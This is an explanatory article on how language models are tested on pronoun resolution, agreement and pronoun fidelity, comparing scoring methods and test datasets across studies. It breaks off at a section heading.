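# Testing language models on pronouns and agreement: what accuracy figures show

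## Pronouns, antecedents and the tests built on them

Pronoun and agreement tests measure how well a language model handles grammar and reference. The model reads a sentence or a short text, then must either choose the word form that fits an earlier noun or identify the noun that a pronoun refers to. Researchers usually report the share of right answers, which is hard to interpret because several crude rules also produce right answers, and some do so very often.

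A pronoun is a word such as *he*, *it* or *they* that stands in for a fuller expression. The earlier expression it refers back to is its antecedent. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where *he* is the pronoun and *Robert* is the antecedent. Linguists call this backward reference anaphora.

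Agreement is the matching of a word's form to the number or gender of another word. An English verb agrees in number with its subject ("the key is", "the keys are"), which need not be the nearest noun. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with *keys*. A noun like *cabinet*, which is next to the verb but differs in number from the subject, is called an attractor. English pronouns can also agree in gender, as in "Anna hurt herself". *Herself* is a reflexive pronoun, which normally needs its antecedent in the same clause. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) illustrates this restriction with "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself". Replacing *himself* with *themselves* would make the sentence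 ungrammatical, because *the bankers* is in the outer clause.

A typical language model receives the first words of a text and computes a probability for each word that could come next. In the example "the children went outside to play", from Linzen and Baroni's *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), training pushes the model to give *play* as much probability as possible after the first five words. The units are actually tokens, which can be fragments of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into three tokens (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Some models, such as BERT, instead fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. No one programs the notion of a subject or an antecedent into either kind of model. If a model gives *are* more probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet", it has learned some regularity from its training text, but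 it remains an open question which regularity it learned.

### Three kinds of test

In an agreement test, the model chooses a word form. Marvin and Linzen pair "The author laughs" with the ungrammatical "The author laugh" and count the model as correct if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. Two sentences like these, which differ in one respect and of which only one is acceptable, are called a minimal pair. The same format works for reflexives, where "The senators embarrassed themselves" is paired with "The senators embarrassed herself".

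In a pronoun resolution test, the model names the pronoun's antecedent. In "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small", the antecedent of *it* is the suitcase, but replacing *small* with *large* changes the answer to the trophy. Pairs of sentences like this are called Winograd schemas. Grammar doesn't help here because both nouns are singular and *it* could refer to either.

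Pronoun fidelity is the newest of the three tasks. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) define it as reusing the pronoun that a text has already given a person. One of their texts opens with "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full" and ends with "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns", where the right answer is *her*. A sentence about a taxpayer who goes by *they* may come in between. Their dataset, RUFF, holds over five million such texts, covering 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: *he*, *she*, singular *they* and the neopronoun *xe*.

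Resolution and fidelity are easy to confuse, but a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested six pairs of open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on both tasks, and accuracy was on average 20 percentage points lower on fidelity. Gautam suggests that fidelity takes more steps: the model has to learn which pronoun belongs to whom, work out whom the blank is about, and supply that person's pronoun in the right grammatical case. However, the two tasks used different texts, which may explain some of the gap.

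Agreement and fidelity can also be hard to tell apart, depending on the language. The English word *vet* has no gender, so only the earlier text can determine the pronoun. German marks gender on the article and the noun, so *die Tierärztin* (a female vet) takes *sie* even if no pronoun has come before. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) used this to separate the two abilities. With no earlier sentence, the seven models it tested were nearly perfect on masculine and feminine nouns but almost never produced the neopronouns *xier* and *en* for gender-neutral nouns. The models could reuse a neopronoun once an opening sentence had stated it. A German score on *sie* can therefore come from the noun's ending alone, while a score on *xier* depends much more on reuse.

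### Why such narrow tasks

General measures of a language model are poor guides to this kind of ability. The standard measure, perplexity, reflects how much probability the model gives to the words of unseen text, and most words are predictable from their neighbours. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison of two models in which the one with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

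The narrow tasks also have clear answers, and people find them easy. Two people who each filled in 600 blanks from RUFF were right 99.8% of the time, and three annotators made no mistakes on 600 of the German texts. However, people do make agreement errors on sentences with attractors, and psycholinguists study those errors, so Marvin and Linzen do not treat human accuracy as a ceiling.

The main appeal of these tests is that the right answer depends on sentence structure, in the case of agreement, or on who or what a pronoun refers to. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so no rule that looks back a fixed distance will always find the subject. Linguists have long used this to argue that people represent sentences as structures and not as strings of words. For pronouns, Porada argues that a system that cannot work out what a pronoun refers to is limited in how far it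 can represent what a text means. Success does not show understanding, however, since the system may have reached the answer some other way. Testing pronoun fidelity also has a practical motive, because calling people by the wrong pronoun can hurt them.

### What counts as tracking the antecedent

The claim that a model "tracks the antecedent" needs a definition that an experiment could contradict. A usable one is that the model's answer changes correctly when the antecedent's features or identity change, and stays the same when anything irrelevant changes.

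In the accountant's text, for example, changing "her stomach" to "his stomach" should change the answer from *her* to *his*. Rewriting the last sentence so that the blank refers to the taxpayer should change the answer to *their*. Making the big meal small, or using *he* for the taxpayer, should leave the answer as *her*.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted both halves from software testing for use on language systems. In its invariance tests, a harmless edit should leave the output unchanged. In its directional expectation tests, an edit should move the output in a known direction. The paper's pronoun items, which are simple hand-made cases, show how far ordinary accuracy can mislead. It tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that were about 91% accurate at judging whether two questions were duplicates. One item paired "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think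 he would reject her?" with the same question about whether she would reject him. These questions are not duplicates, but BERT got 79.0% of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa got 96.6% wrong.

In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) rewrote 285 pronoun resolution sentences in seven ways that keep the right antecedent the same, such as changing the tense, replacing names or making singular people plural. They then measured how often the choice of antecedent stayed the same. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet changed their choice far more often than people did. Changes of gender, number and name affected the models most, whereas people had more trouble with an added relative clause or a passive verb.

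A model that answers *he* to everything is perfectly stable, and one that repeats the last pronoun it saw changes its answer constantly, so neither stability nor change is enough to show tracking. The definition also depends on which edits the tester tries. A model can pass all of them and fail on another, so a claim of tracking should come with a list of the edits. The definition concerns only behaviour, so two models could meet it through quite different internal processes.

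### Rules that give the same answers

Four rival rules come up again and again.

- **The most common form.** The model gives whichever form is most frequent. The simplest model that Marvin and Linzen tested, which counts short word sequences, did this whenever its training text lacked the particular subject and verb together. For pronouns the favourite is *he*: with no context, all the models that Gautam and colleagues tried leaned towards *he/him/his*.
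- **The most recent noun or pronoun.** The verb agrees with the last noun, or the blank repeats the last pronoun. In most English sentences the last noun before the verb is the subject, so for agreement this works very well. Millière describes a case where it fails. In sentences of the type "The girl promised the boys to protect herself", GPT-2 matched the reflexive to the nearer noun and performed at chance.
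- **Word association.** The model picks the person who goes with the other words in the sentence. Janitors go with mopping and children do not, so a blank about who will have to mop the floor needs no reading of the earlier text to find its owner.
- **Gender stereotype.** The occupation alone decides the pronoun: *he* for a technician, *she* for a nurse.

A model can also get every RUFF item right by repeating the first pronoun in the text, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge.

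The rules can give different answers for a text about two people, such as this one, adapted from an example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026): "The technician was hungry because they had skipped lunch. The customer was tired because she had slept badly. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair." The table gives the answer under each rule for this text and five variants.

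| Text | Right answer | Most common form | Most recent pronoun | First pronoun | Word association | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician is *he*, no customer | he | he | he | he | he | he |
| Technician is *they*, no customer | they | he | they | they | they | he |
| Technician is *he*, customer is *she* | he | he | she | he | he | he |
| Technician is *they*, customer is *she* (the text as quoted) | they | he | she | they | they | he |
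| As quoted, but the customer's sentence comes first | they | he | they | she | they | he |
| As quoted, but the last sentence is "The customer finished the repair by ___" | herself | himself | herself | themselves | themselves | no clear answer |

When an item has only one technician, who goes by *he*, every rule gives the right answer, so the item can't separate a model that tracks pronouns from one that doesn't. Adding the customer exposes only the model that repeats the latest pronoun, and a model that uses *he* for every technician still gets full marks.

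The text as quoted is much more useful, because tracking, recency and stereotype lead to three different pronouns. Even a wrong answer is informative, since *she* suggests recency and *he* suggests stereotype or plain frequency. Stereotype and frequency can't be told apart when the blank refers to the technician, because the stereotypical pronoun for technicians is also the most common one. An item about a nurse who goes by *they* would distinguish them.

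A model that repeats the first pronoun still gets full marks on the quoted text, but it fails when the customer's sentence comes first or when the blank refers to the customer. Word association is harder to rule out. It identifies only the technician, so the model must still recall the technician's pronoun, but test writers partly depend on the same association. In "The technician said that she had finished the repair", "she" could in principle be the customer, and only our knowledge of who does repairs rules this out. Gautam and colleagues chose their sentences on this principle. For example, charges for preparing tax returns can belong only to the accountant. The knowledge that makes the answer clear to a person also gives the model a shortcut. In the table's last text, grammar determines the answer instead. The blank takes a reflexive and the customer is the only person in the clause,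 so a model that links repairs to technicians gets it wrong.

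## How a model's answer is obtained and scored

A language model only produces probabilities for tokens, so a tester has to turn those probabilities into an answer before marking it. The four common methods are to compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, compare the probabilities of a few options for a blank, use a variant of sentence scoring made for models that read in both directions, or ask the model a question and search its reply for the answer. The same model can pass an item under one method and fail it under another.

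### Comparing two whole sentences

Multiplying the probabilities that a left-to-right model gives to each token in turn yields the probability of the sentence. The product is tiny, so testers add logarithms instead:

log P(W) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

W is the sentence, w₁ to wₙ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". The member of a minimal pair with the higher sum counts as the model's choice. Tokens before the sentences differ add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Later tokens don't cancel, because the model predicts them from different beginnings.

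Marvin and Linzen chose this method because it covers cases that a single-word comparison can't. "No students have ever lived here" is acceptable and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but the second becomes unacceptable only at *ever*. Comparing *no* with *most* would show only which word more often opens a sentence.

It is less obvious why a higher probability should indicate better grammar. Plenty of grammatical sentences are very improbable, and critics have objected that a model with real grammatical knowledge shouldn't need a second sentence for comparison, since people can judge one sentence at a time. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a derivation. They assume that each message has one correct wording and that speakers garble it with some small probability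 ε. For a message m, the correct sentence and a version with one error then have roughly these probabilities:

log P(correct) ≈ log P(m)

log P(garbled) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The term A, which is assumed to be constant, accounts for how many different errors a speaker could make and how common the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes P(m), so the difference within a pair reflects only the error. When the sentences are unrelated, P(m) does not cancel and can outweigh the other terms.

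Their results fit this account. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by score alone, the area under the curve never exceeded 0.75. This means that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscored a randomly drawn ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

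The argument works only if the sentences in each pair are closely matched. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model may assign the second a higher probability simply because "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia".

This is a problem for pronoun fidelity. "The senators embarrassed herself" is a garbled version of its partner, as the derivation requires. But a pronoun fidelity test might use this text: "The technician was hungry because they had skipped lunch. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair." The correct answer is *they*, but *he* also gives a grammatical sentence, which could be about another man. The two options differ in message, so the probability the model generally gives to messages about a *he* doesn't cancel and affects the score.

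### Comparing the options at the blank

The tester can also give the model only the text before the blank and compare the probabilities of the listed options as the next word. The answer is the option p with the highest P(p | text before the blank), even if a word outside the list is more probable. This is the simplest form of forced choice.

The table uses invented probabilities to show how much that can hide. The middle column gives the probabilities after the technician's text up to the blank, and the last column gives them after only the words "The technician said that".

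| Next word | After the full text | After the last sentence's opening alone |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| he | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| they | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| she | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| all other words | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Forced choice compares the probabilities of the three options, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and returns *he*, which is wrong. If the same model writes freely and always takes the most likely word, it continues with *the*, perhaps as in "the repair was done", and may never use a pronoun for the technician. Forced choice can therefore record a wrong pronoun where the model's own text would contain none. *He* has 60% of the three options' combined probability, but together they have only a fifth of the total.

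Most systems don't always take the likeliest word. They draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which adds another source of disagreement. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, give a formula for it. If the first word the model writes is a pronoun in the right case, the chance that it differs from the forced-choice answer p* is

δ = 1 − P(p*) / (sum of P(p) over all the options)

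In the invented example, even when the model writes one of these pronouns next, the probability that the pronoun differs from the model's forced-choice answer is 1 − 0.12/0.20, or 0.4.

Scoring the whole sentence could change the result again, because it multiplies each pronoun's probability by the probability of the words that follow. If "had finished the repair" were three times as likely after *they* as after *he*, *they* would score higher, by a ratio of 0.15 to 0.12.

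The words that determine the answer can also come after the blank, as the mention of tax returns does in the accountant's text from RUFF. If that text also mentions a taxpayer, a left-to-right model that has processed only the words before the blank doesn't have the information to determine which of the two people the blank refers to. A comparison at the blank would then count a reasonable guess as an error. The comparison is fair for "The customer finished the repair by ___", where all the necessary information comes before the blank.

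The last column of the table allows a correction for what the model would have answered anyway:

score(p) = log P(p | full text) − log P(p | last sentence alone)

Subtracting log probabilities is equivalent to dividing the probabilities. *He* gets 0.12/0.15, or 0.8, *she* gets 1, and *they* gets 5. The corrected answer is *they*, which is right. The opening sentence made *they* five times as likely, but *he* still had a higher probability.

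The corrected score measures only whether the earlier text moved the model's probabilities in the right direction. It removes the advantage *he* gets from being common and from being associated with technicians. A model that repeats the latest pronoun keeps its advantage, because a sentence about a customer who goes by *she* also raises the probability of *she*. A rare form can also get the highest score from a tiny increase in probability. A neopronoun whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has gained a factor of a hundred, but the model would still almost never write it. Reporting the scores with and without context side by side, as Mewes and colleagues do for German, avoids combining them into one number.

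An older correction subtracts each word's overall frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, is

SLOR(W) = (log P(W) − log p(w₁) − … − log p(wₙ)) / n

where p(w) is how often the token occurs in ordinary text. In two sentences of equal length that differ only in a pronoun, the frequencies of the shared words cancel and only those of the two pronouns remain. SLOR therefore corrects for *he* being common in general but not for *he* being expected after *technician*. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues on unpaired sentences, SLOR and a plain average per token did better than scores that ignored length, though neither separated the sentences well.

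### Models that read in both directions

Because BERT and similar models use the words on both sides of a gap, the sum used for left-to-right models isn't available. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester makes one copy of the sentence for each token, replaces that token with a mask, reads off the log-probability of the original token, and adds up the results:

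PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

A masked model such as BERT can score a sentence by hiding each token in turn, predicting it from the rest, and adding up the log probabilities. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore needs twenty runs of the model. The total is not a true log probability for the sentence, because each token helps to predict the others and the same evidence counts more than once, but it still ranks sentences well. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs, BERT and RoBERTa scored this way were more accurate than GPT-2 scored with its ordinary probabilities, by up to 3.9 percentage points.

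The difference between the two kinds of score matters for pronoun texts. When BERT fills the accountant's blank, it can use the words about tax returns. If the tester scores the technician's whole text, the tester also masks the *they* in the first sentence, and the candidate in the blank helps BERT predict it, so a matching pronoun raises the score in both places. A gap between BERT and a GPT-style model may therefore come partly from the scoring. Mewes and colleagues give pseudo-log-likelihood as one likely reason why added sentences affected their two kinds of model differently.

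Words that the tokenizer splits into fragments cause a further problem. BERT reads *souvenir* as "so", "uven" and "ir". With "uven" and "ir" in view, the first fragment is easy to guess, and the same goes for each of the others, so a rare word ends up with a very high score. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that on one set of simple sentences this was enough to give longer sentences better scores on average than shorter ones. Their remedy is to mask the target fragment together with all later fragments of the same word:

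PLL-l2r(W) = sum over all tokens of log P(token | the sentence without that token and without the later tokens of its word)

This raised RoBERTa's BLiMP score from 85.4 to 86.7 for the smaller version and from 86.5 to 87.5 for the larger. Masking every fragment of the word lowered the larger version's score to 85.9. These changes are small, but as large as many differences between models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) instead masks a fixed number of tokens, starting with the target. It tries both one mask and six and keeps the better score for each task, which biases the results slightly upwards.

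Tokenizers often split neopronouns into fragments while leaving *he* and *she* whole, which complicates pronoun tests. In a left-to-right model, the probability of a split pronoun is the product of its fragments' probabilities. Comparing only first fragments would be wrong because many other words may begin with the same letters.

Testers often average the log-probability over tokens to avoid penalising longer options. Mewes and colleagues do this, and Subramonian and colleagues do the equivalent by choosing the pronoun that gives the text the lowest perplexity, which is exp(−log P(W)/n). However, averaging can favour the longer option. Suppose a text with *he* has ten tokens and a log-probability of −30, while the same text with a neopronoun has eleven tokens and −32 (again invented figures). The text with *he* is about seven times as probable, but the neopronoun text has the higher average,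 −2.91 against −3.00. The second fragment of a split word is often nearly certain given the first, and an extra token that is nearly certain raises the average. Publishing both the sum and the average would show how many answers depend on which one is used.

### Asking the model

The remaining procedure is to put the question to the model in words. Hu and Levy (2023) compared this with direct measurement in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. The direct method compares the probabilities of *is* and *are* immediately after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method presents the same words as the start of a sentence, adds a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the two probabilities after that question. A model can favor *are* under the direct method but not under the prompted one, because the prompted method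 also requires it to process the question and answer about its own predictions.

Hu and Levy ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as any of three styles of prompt. The prompted results correlated more weakly with the direct ones as the task and prompt became less like next-word prediction. For models that performed above chance, asking which of two sentences was better gave higher accuracy than asking whether a single sentence was good English. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

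The models were small or old by present standards, and none saw worked examples in the prompt, so the size of the gap may differ in current systems. The reasoning behind the objection still applies, but it is hard to test on many commercial models because their makers don't release the probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for that reason, and OpenAI withdrew full access to another model's probabilities two days before the paper was accepted.

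The wording of a question also affects the score. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded three general benchmarks, none of which tests pronouns, and tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.64. The first figure probably overstates the models' sensitivity to wording, because some of the synonyms damaged the question. In one published example, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which is not the theory's name. Even the smaller drop would matter when comparing two models whose scores are a point apart.

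When the model replies in free text, scoring also requires rules for reading the reply. A careless search for *he* will find a match in *the*. The reply "The answer is her or his" contains the right pronoun but doesn't choose it. Replies with no pronoun need a rule too. Subramonian and colleagues count them as correct because they misgender nobody, but a test that asks for the missing pronoun has to count them as failures. The invented model that continued with "the repair was done" would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

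### How often the procedures disagree

Subramonian and colleagues measured the disagreement between the two methods on real models. They took three collections of texts about people with stated pronouns and converted each so that both methods could run on it. When a collection had blanks, they cut each text off at the blank and had the model generate the next 50 tokens, five times. In a second version, they filled the blank correctly and had the model continue from the end of the text. When a collection had only openings to continue, they took the model's continuation up to its first pronoun and tried the other pronouns in that place.

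Across six open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, forced choice and generation gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those with the neopronoun *xe*. Two methods that both mark most answers correct will often agree by chance, so the researchers also computed a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. On MISGENDERED, a collection of ready-made sentences with blanks, the coefficient lay between about −0.05 and 0.18 when the model continued from the blank. Passing an item by forced choice therefore barely predicted whether a model would use the right pronoun in its own continuation.

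The coefficient was much higher, between about 0.40 and 0.76, when the blanks came from text the models had written themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that models would seldom write the ready-made sentences. But the two methods share most of their text in this version, which by itself should make their results agree more.

Two authors then read 2,400 continuations by hand. The automatic rule had checked only the first pronoun, so it missed wrong pronouns later in the text and wrongly penalised pronouns that referred to somebody else. The reading also showed how often models avoided pronouns by repeating the name or the occupation, which an automatic score would count as success. Llama-70B tended to do this for people who go by *xe* but used pronouns normally for others. Other continuations called a person "a girl" or "a man" with no basis in the text, which no score based on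 pronouns can detect.

### A large gain with several possible causes

Gautam's 2026 study of resolution and fidelity shows that a prompted score can be hard to interpret. Gautam tested whether training on step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic also helps with pronouns, by comparing six original models with versions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Distillation here means further training on text written by a stronger model, in this case about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 of other material.

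Three of the six datasets test resolution (GAP, KnowRef-60K and WinoPron). The other three test fidelity (MISGENDERED and two versions of RUFF, one of which includes a sentence about a second person). The six datasets hold 14,120 items. Each of the twelve models answered every item under five wordings of the prompt, for a total of 847,200 generations. The distilled models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The originals answered directly, because earlier work had found that writing out their reasoning made such models worse at pronoun fidelity. A program then discarded the reasoning and searched the rest of each reply for the right answer. Where the text had a second candidate, the program rejected replies that also mentioned it.

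Accuracy rose by a relative 31% on average after distillation, so a model that started at 40% would end at about 52%. The improvement was statistically significant on every dataset and for every pair of models. Most of the distilled models scored only slightly above the random baseline where one was available.

Gautam and a second annotator labelled 720 of the replies by hand to see what had changed, using 360 prompts and one reply to each from both models in the pair. They agreed on 86% of labels. For fidelity, they used separate labels for a pronoun from the wrong set, a pronoun from the right set in the wrong case (*hers grading policy*), a word that is not a pronoun (*the grading policy*), an ambiguous answer and a failure to answer. Ambiguous and missing answers almost disappeared after distillation. Part of the gain therefore came from better instruction-following, since the distilled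 models gave one definite answer and the originals often had not.

Better reasoning about reference may account for another part. Of the 116 sampled answers that went from wrong to right, 78% came with reasoning that Gautam judged plausible. As Gautam points out, this reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Some of it relied on gender stereotypes or on which noun was the subject. Correct answers also came with implausible reasoning. In one reply about a man whose pronouns were *co/co/cos*, the model wrote that *co* had something to do with couples and that he was therefore looking for close friends, but it still gave the correct form.

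The choice of original models makes it even harder to divide up the gain. DeepSeek chose them, and Gautam could not distil others because DeepSeek had not released the training data. Five of the six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Two of those five had extra training in mathematics. Only Llama-70B had already been trained to follow instructions, and it gained less on resolution and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without a second person. Llama-8B, a base model, improved by 68%. One would expect this pattern if much of the average gain came from learning how to answer a question. Several of the fidelity prompts put base models at a further disadvantage because they end with the test text, which a base model may continue instead of answering.

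Gautam tried to separate the causes by testing other versions of the Qwen models. Extra training in mathematics made no consistent difference. Distillation helped more than ordinary instruction training on resolution, but less on fidelity. The resolution result suggests that distillation improved more than compliance with the prompt. The evidence that formal reasoning transfers to pronouns is therefore reasonably good for resolution and weak for fidelity. A forced choice at the blank, run on both members of each pair, would have been a useful control because it does not depend on a model's ability to follow instructions.

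### Which procedure for which question

For agreement and reflexives, where one sentence of the pair is ungrammatical, the best default is to compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. Comparing only the probabilities of the critical word takes less computation and works equally well if everything that decides the answer comes before that word. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities. For BERT-like models, the equivalent of a sentence's probability is its pseudo-log-likelihood with Kauf and Ivanova's correction.

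Forced choice is suitable for testing whether a model has picked up a person's pronoun from the text, provided that the tester also runs the items without the opening sentence. The raw score shows which option the model chooses, and the change from the score without that sentence shows whether the text affected the choice. When a later word identifies the person, the score has to include that word.

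A forced-choice test can't measure how often a chatbot will misgender someone. Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a system in the way people will use it, which for a chatbot means letting it write its own replies. The tester should draw several replies per item, have people read a sample, and count replies that avoid pronouns separately from those that use the correct ones.

Prompting is the natural way to test whom a model thinks a pronoun refers to, because the answer is a name or a description, and it is the only way to test many closed models. A prompted test needs several wordings of the question, with the spread in accuracy across wordings reported alongside the average, and a separate count of replies that didn't answer the question. Without that count, we can't tell from a comparison between a base model and one trained to follow instructions which is better at pronouns.

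## Where the test sentences come from, and how that changes the score

Even with a fixed scoring method, the choice of test sentences can affect which of two systems scores higher. Some test sentences are attested, meaning that someone wrote or said them for reasons unrelated to the test. Others are constructed, meaning that a researcher or a paid crowdworker wrote them for the test, or a program generated them from a template.

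### What each kind of sentence controls

The best-known collection of naturally occurring text for this purpose is OntoNotes, in which experts marked expressions that refer to the same thing in news, conversations, web pages and other text. Linguists call this relation coreference, and it includes the link between a pronoun and its antecedent. PreCo has similar markings for English exam texts, ARRAU for news and spoken conversation, and GAP for ambiguous pronouns in Wikipedia. Linguistics students annotated GUM, which adds genres such as web forums and video blogs. OntoGUM is a version of GUM that follows the OntoNotes rules.

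Collections like these contain pronouns in roughly the mix that readers meet, and many of them are easy to resolve. Porada cites Jerry Hobbs's 1978 finding that simple rules, such as choosing a noun close by in the sentence's structure, resolve many pronouns in ordinary text. Agreement in Wikipedia sentences is mostly easy too. A high score on attested text may therefore come mostly from easy cases. More informative cases, such as a nurse who goes by *xe* in a text that also mentions a man, hardly ever appear. Each sentence also exists in only one version, so the tester can't see whether the model's answer changes when the antecedent does.

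Faulty annotation can lower a score. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on 27 datasets in 19 languages. The organisers' baseline system scored only 6.8 out of 100 on a Latin collection. The organisers later found that their conversion program had ignored one of the two ways the original annotators recorded links. After they fixed this, the baseline reached 37 in a preliminary run.

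Templates give the tester far more control. In RUFF, the pronoun fidelity dataset, Gautam and colleagues could change the occupation, the pronoun or the number of sentences about a second person and leave the rest of the text alone. But millions of texts built from a limited number of sentence frames are not millions of independent tests. A model that handles one frame badly for a reason unrelated to pronouns can get thousands of items wrong, and a frame that happens to suit a shortcut can inflate the score across just as many.

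Hand-written puzzles such as Winograd schemas focus on cases that their writers expect to be hard for machines. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", both candidates are male and singular, so neither gender nor number shows who "he" is. Puzzle writers remove these clues, which settle many ordinary pronouns, so the puzzles don't test whether a system can use them.

### Eleven datasets in one format

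Researchers have often assumed that a system good at these puzzles must also be good at ordinary pronouns, since the puzzles are supposed to be harder. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, named this the challenge set assumption and stated it formally. For two systems θ and φ, a challenge set C and another dataset D for the same task, it is

U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) ⟹ U(θ, D) > U(φ, D)

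where U is the system's score, in this case accuracy. In words, if θ beats φ on the puzzles, it also beats φ on the other dataset. The assumption concerns only the order of the systems, so both may score higher or lower on D than on C. Porada allows that this may oversimplify what researchers believe, but argues that it captures a common unstated expectation.

Porada and Cheung converted eleven datasets to the Winograd format, in which each item has a passage, a pronoun and two candidate antecedents, exactly one of which is correct. Six of the datasets contain attested sentences and five contain Winograd-like ones. For a collection such as OntoNotes, a program found each pronoun on a fixed list and extracted the sentence containing it and the two sentences before. The program kept the passage if it contained a single antecedent and at least one other annotated expression that referred to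 something else. If there were several such expressions, the program picked one at random as the wrong candidate.

The main comparison was between Maverick and Llama 3.1 70B. Maverick is a supervised system that learned from the training part of OntoNotes, in which people had marked the right answers. Llama 3.1 70B is a general language model, tested in the version trained to follow instructions. Its prompt contained 32 worked examples, and it had to choose which of the two candidates the pronoun referred to. The table omits the sixth attested dataset, which had only 33 usable items.

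| Dataset | Source of the sentences | Items | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversation, web | 1,642 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| OntoGUM | Web forums, video blogs and other genres | 236 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| PreCo | English exams | 2,248 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ARRAU | News, conversation | 411 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 832 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| KnowRef-60K | Forum posts altered by a program | 3,061 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
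| DPR | Written for the test | 558 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SuperGLUE Winograd set | Mostly written for the test | 146 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Original Winograd set | Written for the test | 180 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Winogrande, items about people | Written by crowdworkers | 209 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Many results in the table contradict the assumption. Llama beats Maverick on the original Winograd set by 0.82 to 0.71 but loses on two attested datasets, OntoGUM (0.84 to 0.90) and PreCo (0.88 to 0.94). Llama also loses on KnowRef-60K, which belongs to the Winograd-like group but was built from forum posts.

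The assumption did hold in an easier comparison. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B generally beat dcoref, an older system built from hand-written rules, on both kinds of sentence. Puzzle scores were therefore some evidence of how well a system would handle ordinary text, but they did not show which of two strong systems would handle it better.

Llama's accuracy stays between 0.73 and 0.88 throughout the table, and four of its five scores on attested sentences are higher than its score on the original Winograd set. The table therefore doesn't show that ordinary pronouns were harder for Llama than puzzles. Maverick's accuracy ranges from 0.60 to 0.96, so the reversal comes largely from Maverick's sharp drop on puzzles.

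Some of Maverick's lead on OntoNotes also comes from having been trained on that dataset, whose test texts share much of their vocabulary with the training texts. When Porada and Cheung substituted a version of Maverick trained on PreCo, accuracy on OntoNotes fell from 0.96 to 0.71, below Llama's 0.87. The OntoNotes row is therefore weak evidence about attested text in general. PreCo, ARRAU and GAP are better evidence, because Maverick was not trained on any of them and still led by 3 to 11 points.

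The smaller datasets also call for some caution. Only 180 of the 273 original Winograd items fitted the format, so the 11-point gap there amounts to about 20 items. On OntoGUM the gap is about 14 items.

### Why the order might reverse

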